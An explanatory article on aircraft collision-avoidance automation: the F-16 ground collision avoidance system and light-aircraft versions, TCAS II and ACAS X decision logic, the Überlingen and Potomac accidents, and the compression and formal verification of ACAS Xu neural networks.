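Avoiding harm comes first because a faulty system could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. For instance, if the system cannot verify that its orientation sensors are right, it may be unable to determine which way is up. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by a University of Tulsa group working with the US aviation agency, uses this example to explain why such a system should switch itself off when there is doubt.

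Avoiding nuisance activations ranks above saving the aircraft mainly because pilots can turn the system off, as they did with the earlier warnings. Suppose one version would prevent 98 per cent of crashes if it were always on, but annoys pilots so much that they fly with it off half the time. It would then prevent only 49 per cent. A version that prevents 90 per cent but stays on all the time would save far more people. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely.

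For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues propose maximum failure rates that reflect a similar order of priorities. The system could fail to clear the terrain up to once per 1,000 flight hours, but it could create a collision risk where none existed no more than once per 10,000 hours near airports and once per 100,000 hours in cruise. Harm must therefore be 10 to 100 times rarer than a failure to help. They took these rates from rules for systems that prevent mid-air collisions, not from data on aircraft hitting the ground.

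The order also leaves gaps in protection. Griffin and colleagues report that the system could have prevented all past F-16 accidents of this kind in which the landing gear was up. A landing aircraft has to descend to the ground, and LeClair and colleagues cite a landing-gear interlock as an example of a limit on what such a system can prevent. Lyons and colleagues give a slightly lower design figure of up to 98 per cent of past accidents.

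### Results in tests and in service

Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights, without a failure. Fabara puts the total for the 2010 tests at more than 2,000, perhaps because those tests also covered a function that lets a disoriented pilot start the recovery by hand. With 1,670 successes and no failures, the failure rate under those conditions was probably below 0.2 per cent. But test teams choose their dives in advance, so the rate may differ for dives that pilots enter by accident.

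The system has since worked in unplanned dives. A student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. According to Airman Magazine, he was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright and pulled up. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research showing that a pilot who blacks out this way is incapacitated for 28 seconds in total, so no warning could have saved him. The instructor did not know at first whether the student or the system had flown the recovery. They worked it out later from the cockpit recording.

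In the first reported save, during a steep attack on a ground target, the pilot was conscious and helped with the pull-up. Counting saves therefore involves some judgement about what the pilot would have done alone. Air Force Magazine gives the height of that first recovery as just over 500 feet in one place and 1,680 feet in another.

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin has an interest in the figure because it helped develop the system and is selling it to Israel. The figure is still plausible, given that in 2012 the US Air Force expected the system to save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of its F-16s.

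The FAA VAIL Project states, on an undated page promoting the technology, that no F-16 has flown into the ground since the system was installed "over 8 years ago". At the 1992 to 2004 rate of about 2.6 such accidents a year, there would have been around 21 in eight years. Part of the drop may have other causes, and some 400 older US F-16s had analogue flight computers that could not run the software without new hardware. Still, a fall to zero is hard to explain without the system. The claim does not cover other F-16 losses, such as those from mid-air collisions.

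Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California about why they trusted or distrusted the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it did not act too early. They also valued its reliability, the arrows that let them anticipate a recovery, and the similarity of its recoveries to their own. All of them had extensive experience of the system, so squadron pilots may see it differently. The researchers did not measure trust numerically. They also worried that pilots could trust the system too much and use the arrows to judge how low it is safe to fly.

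More air forces are adopting the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two of its carrier aircraft. Taiwan was still waiting for it when one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026. According to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), Taiwan then asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, and they have been testing new flight software released in July.

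### Why light aircraft need different numbers

Small private aircraft also fly into the ground, and the FAA has paid for research into a version for them. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated software that is part of a larger NASA run-time assurance system, in which a simple monitor can take over from the pilot or autopilot. They worked out how Cessna 172s had flown from the positions the aircraft broadcast by radio from January to April 2021, then checked when the software would have intervened. Nobody flew with the system in this part of the study.

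The software would have intervened at least once in 34 per cent of 8,241 flight segments. It would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 flight hours, or about twice an hour. LeClair and colleagues suggest a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours in cruise, and one per ten hours for flights that stay low over mountains. Two activations an hour is 20 times the more lenient limit, though neither limit was meant for practice landings.

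Most of the activations happened near runways. The software ignores threats inside a rectangle around each known runway, and in March 2021 this cut the share of segments with an activation from 60 to 34 per cent. Many of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles, often when pilots were practising touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and takes off again. Sometimes errors in the position data placed an aircraft beside the runway when the aircraft was actually on it. In less than 1 per cent of the flights, the recorded altitude suddenly fell almost to zero.

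The true nuisance rate is uncertain. The reconstruction ignored wind and had to infer how steeply each aircraft was banking. The researchers also judged some activations to be justified, including several on a flight where the pilot was practising emergency landings away from a runway. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations on 53 flights with a related version of the software, including low flights and flights near airports. That aircraft had its own sensors, which may explain part of the difference. But 61 hours of flying are too few to show that a system meets a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours.

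The software that Hook and colleagues had checked for nuisance activations prevented 98.45 per cent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of its failures came at very low speed over steep mountains. Most activations left a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the ground, which suggests that the software acted earlier than necessary.

A light aircraft can't simply copy the F-16's recovery, because its autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g and its engine may be too weak to climb over a ridge. But at 120 knots, a 2 g pull bends its path into an arc with a radius of about 1,280 feet, compared with nearly 5,000 feet for the F-16 in the dive above, so it can often turn away instead. The NASA software therefore predicts three escape paths: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It waits until only one would still clear the terrain, then flies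 that one, so it can intervene late without pulling as hard as a fighter.

The timing has to change as well. The 1.5-second figure came from test pilots who were alert and had chosen to dive at the ground. LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the system to activate 4 to 10 seconds before the last moment when recovery is possible if the pilot is a disoriented civilian. They note that even airline crews are expected to take about five seconds to respond to a collision alert.

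A system with a longer threshold of 4 to 10 seconds would try to stop every landing unless something switched it off, because an aircraft descending gently at 500 feet per minute drops 33 to 83 feet in that time. With the F-16's threshold of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, the same descent covers only 2 to 7 feet. Lowering a fighter's landing gear also signals that the pilot means to land. A Cessna 172's wheels are always down, so the software has to infer this from a map of runways, which doesn't work when the pilot is landing in a field.

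Lyons and colleagues had expected only the recovery manoeuvre to change between aircraft, with the timing criterion staying the same. That criterion may suit alert pilots who are close to the ground on purpose. But for a civilian who has flown into cloud and lost track of the horizon, intervening several seconds earlier would not interrupt anything the pilot meant to do.

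## Aircraft collision avoidance: from written rules to computed tables

Auto GCAS avoids the ground, which is fixed and mapped. A system that avoids other aircraft has to allow for a pilot who may climb or turn at any moment, and for the other aircraft having a collision avoidance system of its own. Large airliners have carried such systems since the early 1990s. The current one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), follows rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. In its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a computed table replaces most of those rules. Both systems give commands to the pilots instead of flying the aircraft, so the designers had to make assumptions about whether and how quickly pilots would obey.

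### How TCAS II chooses a command

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track each aircraft's distance and altitude. From these it estimates the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau:

τ = range / closing speed

Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots would meet in 18 seconds. If one were overtaking the other at 60 knots, they would meet in three minutes. A threshold in seconds therefore suits both cases, whereas a threshold in miles would be too late for one or too early for the other. The FAA attributes the idea to John Morrell of the Bendix company.

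Tau can mislead when two aircraft close very slowly. If they are a quarter of a mile apart and closing at 10 knots, tau is 90 seconds, although a slight turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the remedy. The designers set a safety radius around the aircraft, and the system roughly estimates the time until the intruder crosses it. The system also applies a similar vertical test, and issues a command only if the intruder fails both. The thresholds rise with altitude, so two airliners at cruising height get a command earlier than they would near an airport, where aircraft routinely pass closer together.

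Pilots usually hear a traffic advisory first, "Traffic, traffic", which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, they receive a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. TCAS II never commands a turn because it cannot measure the other aircraft's bearing precisely enough.

To choose between climbing and descending, the system predicts the result of each. It assumes that the pilot does nothing for five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). With 18 seconds to go, an aircraft in level flight would accelerate upward for about three seconds after the delay, then climb steadily for ten, gaining about 290 feet. According to the FAA, commands should produce a separation of at least 300 to 700 feet, so 18 seconds is barely enough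 even at low altitude.

The system chooses the direction that does not take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, provided the predicted separation reaches the required minimum, even when crossing would give more separation. Otherwise, it chooses whichever direction gives the greater separation. If the two are equal, it commands a descent under a written tie-break rule.

When both aircraft have TCAS II, they exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. Normally the first aircraft to choose a direction keeps it. If they choose incompatible directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other has to switch. The address is unrelated to which aircraft could manoeuvre more safely, but both systems can compare the two addresses immediately and reach the same answer.

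### Why the written rules became hard to change

The main measure of TCAS II is how much it reduces near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. FAA safety studies estimate that less than a tenth as many occur with the system as without it, even though it causes a few.

Improving the system was slow. Engineers simulated large numbers of encounters, looked for those that went badly, edited the rules and ran the simulations again. A version published in 1993 reduced nuisance activations at low altitude, but pilots using it often strayed much further from their assigned altitude than the 300 feet that studies had predicted, which disrupted air traffic control. Version 7.0 followed in 1997 and version 7.1 in 2008.

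Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory report that the collision avoidance logic had come to contain "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". Engineers could still read such a rule, but they could not be sure what would go wrong if they removed it. When they tried to correct how the system calculated the period in which two aircraft might meet, they caused unexpected effects elsewhere in the logic. They would also have had to retune many of the parameters to accommodate satellite-based position reports and closer spacing between aircraft.

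The rules also project each aircraft's path as a straight line. Because aircraft do not always fly straight, the designers enlarged the protected zone, so the system alerts pilots to many aircraft that would have passed safely. The Lincoln Laboratory team proposed to describe the uncertainty directly, specify how bad each outcome would be, and have a computer work out when to give a command.

### ACAS X as a Markov decision process

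A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It assumes that the probability of each possible next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken, not on how the present situation arose. In *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013) describe a prototype of ACAS X using this model.

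The prototype describes each state, or possible situation, with five quantities: the altitude difference between the aircraft (31 values), the vertical speed of each aircraft (25 values each), the time until they could meet horizontally (41 values), and the command now in force together with the pilot's response to it (19 values). The designers limited each quantity to these values, which gives about 15 million states.

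The actions are the 11 commands the system can choose from, including no command at all. Some are mild, such as "do not climb". Others call for a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, or at 2,500 if the first command is not working.

A transition probability is the chance that a particular state will follow the present one after a given action. If the system commands a climb, its own aircraft will probably be climbing a few seconds later, but the other aircraft's vertical speed varies at random.

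Costs express what the designers want to avoid. These are the main ones in the prototype:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Strengthening a command | 0.009 |
| Reversing a command | 0.008 |
| First command in an encounter | 0.0025 |
| Weakening a command | 0.001 |

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, combines all this:

Jₖ(s) = minimum over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

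Here Jₖ(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s with k seconds left. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this leads to state s′. The sum weights the future cost of each possible next state by its probability.

The computer solves the equation backwards. With no time left, the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 0 otherwise. From these values, the computer calculates the expected cost of each action one second earlier. It uses the lowest expected cost in each state to calculate the costs for the second before that, and so on back to 40 seconds. The finished table holds the expected cost of every permitted action in every state.

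In flight, the system finds the table entries nearest to the present situation and averages them. The table has to store costs because commands such as "climb" and "descend" can't be averaged. Like the braking table in the pedestrian study, the system also weights the entries by how likely each state is, and it gives the command with the lowest expected cost.

To see how the penalties work in a single decision, suppose that a collision has a penalty of 1, an alert has a penalty of 0.001, and nothing else matters. The probability of a collision is 0.003 without an alert and 0.001 with one.

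Expected cost without an alert: 0.003 × 1 = 0.003

Expected cost with an alert: 0.001 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.002

The system alerts the pilot because the alert cuts the probability of a collision by more than 0.001, the cost assigned to an alert. If the alert had only reduced the probability from 0.003 to 0.0025, its expected cost would have been 0.0035, compared with 0.003 for not alerting, and the system would not have issued it. At the prototype's alert cost of 0.0025, the system would not alert in either case.

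In a simulated encounter from a related study, the computed logic commanded a descent because its expected cost was 0.044, compared with 0.055 for a climb and 0.046 for no command. TCAS II gave the same command six seconds later, too late to prevent a near collision. Such examples are easy to select, and Kochenderfer and colleagues also show one in which TCAS II prevented a near collision and the computed logic did not.

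### Judgement in the costs and the models

As with the braking table, the penalties and the model determine when the prototype gives a command. When two aircraft fly level and straight at each other, it gives its command about five seconds later than TCAS II. A designer who wants earlier commands has to lower the penalty for an alert or change the assumptions about how aircraft move.

The costs are decision parameters that set how many alerts count as much as one near collision. In the prototype, each alert has a cost of 0.0025, so one near collision counts as much as 400 alerts. At 0.001, it would count as much as 1,000. Asmar and Kochenderfer report that they chose the costs "after several iterations of tuning the logic". The figure did not come from asking passengers or pilots what a false alarm is worth. Kochenderfer and colleagues had suggested a similar approach because people find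 relative costs hard to think about. A designer could decide how safe the system must be and then look for the alert cost that achieves it. An alert cost chosen this way is based on a safety target, even though it looks like an estimate of how bad an alarm is.

The transition probabilities also affect how cautious the system is, as they did in the pedestrian study. Engineers can check these probabilities against radar recordings, but not the penalty assigned to an alert.

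Written rules also remain in the system, in the form of costs. In the cost table, a change of command that the designers want to prohibit has a cost of 1, the same as a near collision. The system adds other costs in flight that are not in the table. One of these is infinite and applies to every command when the aircraft is below about 1,000 feet, so no expected benefit can outweigh it.

Like the braking table, this one is far too large to read entry by entry. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned that people might not be able to follow the logic directly, and that the safety community would then need confidence in the method that produced it. The table also needs a lot of memory, so researchers later replaced it with neural networks.

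### A pilot who may not respond in five seconds

The first computed tables kept TCAS II's assumption that a pilot responds after exactly five seconds. As a result, when two aircraft were close in altitude and less than about five seconds from meeting, the best action in the table was to give no command. A real pilot might respond in two seconds, but in the model no pilot could respond in time, so an alert added a penalty without preventing a collision.

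In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced the fixed delay with a probability. In their model, the pilot has a one in six chance of responding immediately and the same chance in each following second. The average delay is still five seconds, but about 13 per cent of pilots take more than ten seconds.

They built two versions, which differ in what happens when the system changes its command. In one, the pilot either follows the new command or stops following any. In the other, the pilot may carry on with the old command for a while. They then tested tables computed with different pilot models, along with TCAS II, on half a million simulated encounters in which only one aircraft had a collision avoidance system. These are the near collisions per 100,000 encounters:

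| System | Fixed delay | Random delay, pilot may ignore a changed command | Random delay, pilot may continue the old command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table computed with a fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Table computed with a random delay | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| TCAS II | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 |

The random-delay table in the middle row assumes that pilots may ignore a changed command. When pilots behaved differently from the model, near collisions rose by 142 or 61 per cent with the fixed-delay table, but fell by 18 or 10 per cent with the random-delay table. Those percentages exaggerate the difference between the tables, because pilots with a fixed delay are easier to protect. In a fairer comparison, where both tables were used with pilots who might ignore a changed command, the fixed-delay table allowed almost twice as many near collisions as the random-delay table.

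This robustness had only small drawbacks. When pilots responded after a fixed delay, the two tables performed almost equally well, and the random-delay table gave a command in 12.9 per cent of encounters, compared with 11.5 per cent for the other table and 47.5 per cent for TCAS II. However, the computed tables strengthened their commands more often than TCAS II did, and the simulations left out realistic sensor errors.

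The fixed delay failed because the computer optimised for it exactly. A table computed for pilots who always take five seconds to respond can delay a command until the last moment such a pilot could act on it, which is too late for a pilot who takes eight. When the model includes slow pilots, the table accounts for the risk of waiting.

### Opposite orders at Überlingen

Neither of these models includes a pilot who deliberately does the opposite of the first command. That happened on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Russian passenger aircraft and a cargo aircraft, both with TCAS II, were approaching each other at the same altitude. An air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Their TCAS II issued a climb command, and the cargo aircraft's issued a descend command. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed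 TCAS II, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

The two systems had coordinated correctly, since one commanded a climb and the other a descent. The controller's plan would probably have worked too if the cargo aircraft had stayed level. The Russian crew had seconds to decide whether to follow the controller or their collision avoidance system.

One remedy is a rule for pilots, who now learn that a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. The advisory takes priority because the two TCAS II units exchange messages every second, while a controller may not know what either unit has commanded.

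The other remedy was to change the logic. *TCAS II version 7.1* explains that the earlier version sometimes failed to reverse a command when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This could happen when one crew followed a controller instead of the system. If both aircraft are descending, the crew obeying the system needs a new command to climb. Version 7.1 allows more reversals of this kind. The FAA traces the push for the change to Überlingen and to a near collision in Japan in 2001, where pilots had also flown against the displayed command.

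ACAS X can approach the problem more generally. In the design that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested, the system estimates whether its own pilot is complying. It compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed each possible response would produce, and updates the probabilities every second. In their example encounter, ten seconds after the pilot started to respond to a stronger descent command, the system estimated a 95 per cent probability of compliance. Non-compliance is another state in the table, with its own best command.

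Even so, the 2013 prototype includes a hand-written restriction on reversals. When two aircraft equipped with the system are within 200 feet of each other vertically, an infinite cost can prevent the one with priority from reversing for ten seconds after it receives a conflicting message. This presumably stops both aircraft from changing direction at once. But the restriction applies when the aircraft are close in altitude, as they were in the cases where version 7.0 failed to reverse.

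### Checking 648 billion entries

The simulations show how often a table fails in typical encounters, but they cannot rule out a bad entry somewhere in it. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used mathematical proof to look for such entries. They worked with the development team on a version for airliners that was much larger than the 2013 prototype.

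They began with a formula for the safe region of each command. For a command to climb, for example, the formula describes every position of the other aircraft from which a near collision is impossible if the pilot obeys. It allows for the time the pilot takes to respond and the acceleration that follows. They then proved the formula correct using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. If the aircraft start in a safe region and the pilot follows the command, the aircraft will not come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The proof covers continuous motion and any number of successive safe commands.

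The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and direction and has no collision avoidance system of its own.

Finally, the team compared the safe regions with the command at each of the table's 648,591,384,375 grid points. For a pilot who responds after three seconds, the command was safe, or no safe command was available, at 97.7 per cent of the points. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the table gave a command that could lead to a near collision although a safe one was available.

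The 2.3 per cent is a share of grid points, not an accident rate. Every grid point has equal weight, including situations that hardly ever occur, such as an airliner climbing at 10,000 feet per minute. The analysis also treats each command as final, whereas ACAS X would often correct a poor one a few seconds later. The other 97.7 per cent of situations are not all safe, since they include some where the aircraft are already too close for any command to help.

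In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descends at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet horizontally after about 22 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the climbing aircraft will by then be about 1,000 feet above the other. But the table's command to its pilot is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft gains another 155 feet while levelling off. In 22 seconds the other aircraft descends 1,111 feet, to 89 feet above the first aircraft's starting altitude, so the first aircraft passes 66 feet above it.

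The command would have turned a safe crossing into a near collision. The team traced the error mainly to how the table estimated when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system. In another counterexample, the table gave no command although an aircraft 1,000 feet above was descending and only 150 feet away horizontally. An immediate descent would have avoided the near collision, but a descent started one second later would not have.

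The comparison covered only the grid points. Between them, averaging can produce a command that is not the best at any surrounding point. The comparison also left out the costs the system adds in flight, including costs for coordination with other aircraft and closeness to the ground. The proof therefore does not cover the infinite cost that blocks every command below about 1,000 feet.

### The Potomac collision and the altitude cut-off

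On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional airliner was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport from the south. The controller asked the crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33 (NTSB, 2026). Meanwhile, an Army helicopter was following a charted route down the Potomac River at low altitude. The two aircraft collided over the river about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board.

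The helicopter did not have TCAS II, but its transponder was working, so the airliner's TCAS II could track it. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the airliner's crew heard the traffic advisory "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. The spoken alert did not include a direction, and the crew were busy with the approach. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone and to obey a resolution advisory at once, but the system did not issue a resolution advisory.

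TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when the aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The gap between the two figures stops the advisories from switching on and off when an aircraft flies close to the limit. An airliner descending at 700 feet per minute is below 900 feet for its last 77 seconds in the air, when the crew can get a warning about another aircraft but no instruction on how to avoid it. When the NTSB asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude resolution advisories stop, only one knew. Pilots who do not know about the cut-off could take the lack of an instruction to mean that the other aircraft is not a serious threat.

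The designers set the cut-off to prevent nuisance activations. Aircraft waiting on the ground to take off had been triggering commands in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to reduce these false alarms. This removed much of the reason for the cut-off, but nobody adjusted the altitudes.

There are other reasons for a cut-off. A command to descend is dangerous near the ground, and TCAS II already has separate, higher limits for those commands. Near airports, pilots often keep clear of each other by eye, at distances that would trigger a command. If crews kept getting commands to abandon sound approaches, they might stop obeying them promptly, much as fighter pilots learned to ignore their ground warnings.

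The NTSB concluded that TCAS II had operated as designed but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and the cut-off. The system met its specification, but the specification was wrong for this situation. ACAS X would not have given a command either, because its designers had copied the cut-off from TCAS II. When investigators simulated the accident with the airliner version, ACAS Xa, the traffic advisory came eight seconds earlier but no resolution advisory followed. Lowering the cut-off to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. This result comes from a single accident and does not show how many false commands a 300-foot cut-off would cause at busy airports.

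The infinite cost in ACAS X prevents the system from issuing any command at low altitude, even when a collision is almost certain. If the extra cost were instead large but finite, say 0.05, the system would stay silent in most doubtful cases but would still issue a command whenever doing so cut the probability of a near collision by more than about 0.05. The 2013 prototype already adds a finite cost of 0.005 to "do not climb" below about 1,100 feet, but at slightly lower altitudes the infinite cost on all commands overrides it.

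In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft of the kinds that must now carry TCAS II, and retrofitting it to existing ones. It asked the FAA to study whether the cut-offs in ACAS Xa could safely be lower and, if so, to require the change throughout the fleet. It also wants helicopters in the busiest airspace to carry ACAS Xr once its standard is ready. In the simulations, fitting ACAS Xr to the helicopter reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 50 per cent with no change to the airliner's cut-off.

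Earlier FAA studies credit ACAS Xa with a 20 per cent improvement in safety and 65 per cent fewer alerts, but no airliner was using it when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026. Engineers had finished the standard in 2018, but the European regulator did not recognise it until March 2025. Boeing and Airbus would not fit ACAS Xa before then because they could not certify it in Europe. No rule requires airlines to switch to it.

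A bill in the US House of Representatives, the ALERT Act, would require the FAA to evaluate lower cut-offs. The results would go to a committee of industry and labour representatives, which would be required only to consider them when advising the FAA. The NTSB objected that the bill did not fully carry out the board's recommendation.

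## Neural networks in place of the collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, and it can command turns as well as climbs and descents. Like the airliner version, it relies on a computed table, and the part for turns alone takes up several gigabytes. Researchers have therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table. These are still prototypes, and the certified system uses the table. The networks are useful to study because the table gives the intended command for every situation it covers, so researchers can compare each learned command with the explicit one. They can't do this for a network trained on recordings of human drivers, because the drivers never wrote down what they would do in each situation.

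### From gigabytes to 45 networks

The full computation produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) reports that engineers made the table 180 times smaller by removing some entries where neighbouring scores were similar. It still took more than 2 GB, with five scores for each of 120 million states. The five tables used in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) take up 944 MB each, about 4.7 GB in total. By comparison, a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

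Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 weights, which fits in 2.4 MB. A later design uses 45 smaller networks and selects one based on the previous command (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine bands). The selected network takes the remaining five quantities as input: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the command with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes up 53 KB, so all 45 also total about 2.4 MB.

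Even a tiny error in the network's scores can change which command it chooses, because the best and second-best commands often have nearly equal scores. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best command look worse or another command look better. With this penalty, the single network kept 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn commands, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with an ordinary error measure, so the size of the penalty also affects which commands the network gives.

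They then simulated more than 1.5 million encounters. The probability of a near collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, and the network also gave slightly fewer alerts. The network probably did better than the table it copies because its scores vary smoothly, while the table's commands change in jumps from one grid point to the next. As a result, the network sometimes commands a turn a little sooner. In one simulated encounter, turning sooner let the drone pass in front of the other aircraft, whereas the table's command came too late. However, the simulated encounters were mostly near misses, so they show little about how often the network would interrupt ordinary flights.

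### Where the networks depart from the table

In April 2026 Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, one network for each previous command. They counted how often the network's command matched the table's, separately for states where the table gives "clear of conflict" and states where it commands a turn.

| Network | Agreement where no turn is needed | Agreement where a turn is needed |
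|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

An average over all states would obscure the results in the right-hand column, because most states need no manoeuvre. If 95 per cent of states needed none, the first network would agree with the table in 0.95 × 97.8 + 0.05 × 57.4, or about 95.8 per cent of states. A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would score 95 per cent without ever commanding a turn. The states that need no turn are easy to learn because they form large, uniform regions. Turn commands fill narrower regions with complicated borders, where a small error changes the command.

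Not every disagreement is dangerous. The comparison treats giving a weak left instead of a strong left the same as giving no command, and where two commands have nearly equal scores, either may be good enough. Some of the mismatch may also come from a change in the table. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the networks used in early verification work as prototypes trained on an early version of the table. The five tables of 2026 together have about 450 million states, compared with 120 million in the earlier one, so at least the grid has changed. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, these networks could not replace the current table in their present form.

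### Proving what a network can command

Simulations and point-by-point comparisons cover a finite number of situations, but distances, angles and speeds vary continuously. To cover every value in a range, researchers state a property as a set of input ranges and a set of forbidden outputs. One example from Boniol and colleagues concerns a slower aircraft directly behind:

- the distance is between 8,500 and 62,000 feet
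- the bearing is within 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) of directly behind
- the headings differ by at most 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees)
- the other aircraft is no faster than the drone
- any command except "clear of conflict" is forbidden

A verification program searches for a counterexample, a point that satisfies the conditions but produces a forbidden output. If the program proves that none exists, the property holds for every value in the ranges.

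The search is possible because each hidden unit simply adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once the program assumes which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear and can be handled by the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. But 300 units with two possibilities each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

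Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive units. It first ignores the rule that connects each unit's total to its output and looks for values that satisfy everything else. It then repairs the units that break the rule, one at a time. The solver splits the problem in two only when a unit keeps breaking the rule, with the unit active (its total positive) in one half and inactive (its total negative or zero) in the other.

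A network with one input x, between 0 and 2, shows how a split finds an error. Its two hidden units are max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x), its output is their sum, and any output below 0.5 is forbidden. The output is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so testing only those two points misses the error. When the solver checks the case where the first unit is positive, the second is zero and the output is x − 1. That is below 0.5 whenever x is between 1 and 1.5, so x = 1.2 is a counterexample.

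The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test for verification programs. One property requires a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. The usual test applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network, which makes 186 checks. The checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

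These checks are now easy for verification programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave each program 116 seconds per check, and three programs solved all 186, many of them in a few seconds. They proved that the network satisfies the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. One of the three, vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second in the whole competition. A new set of 50 checks tested whether the networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Four programs found counterexamples to all 50. This makes the networks' behaviour harder to predict, but it does not make them unsafe, since the right command need not depend on the inputs in such a simple way.

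The verification programs also make mistakes. On the 186 checks, three of the 13 programs lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, although one unfinished program accounted for 46 of the 50 faults. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a program that reports a proof does not yet have to supply anything others can check. Confidence in the 139 proofs therefore rests largely on several programs having reached the same answers. Most of the programs also analyze the network as if its arithmetic were exact, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds numbers, which can matter very close to the border between two commands.

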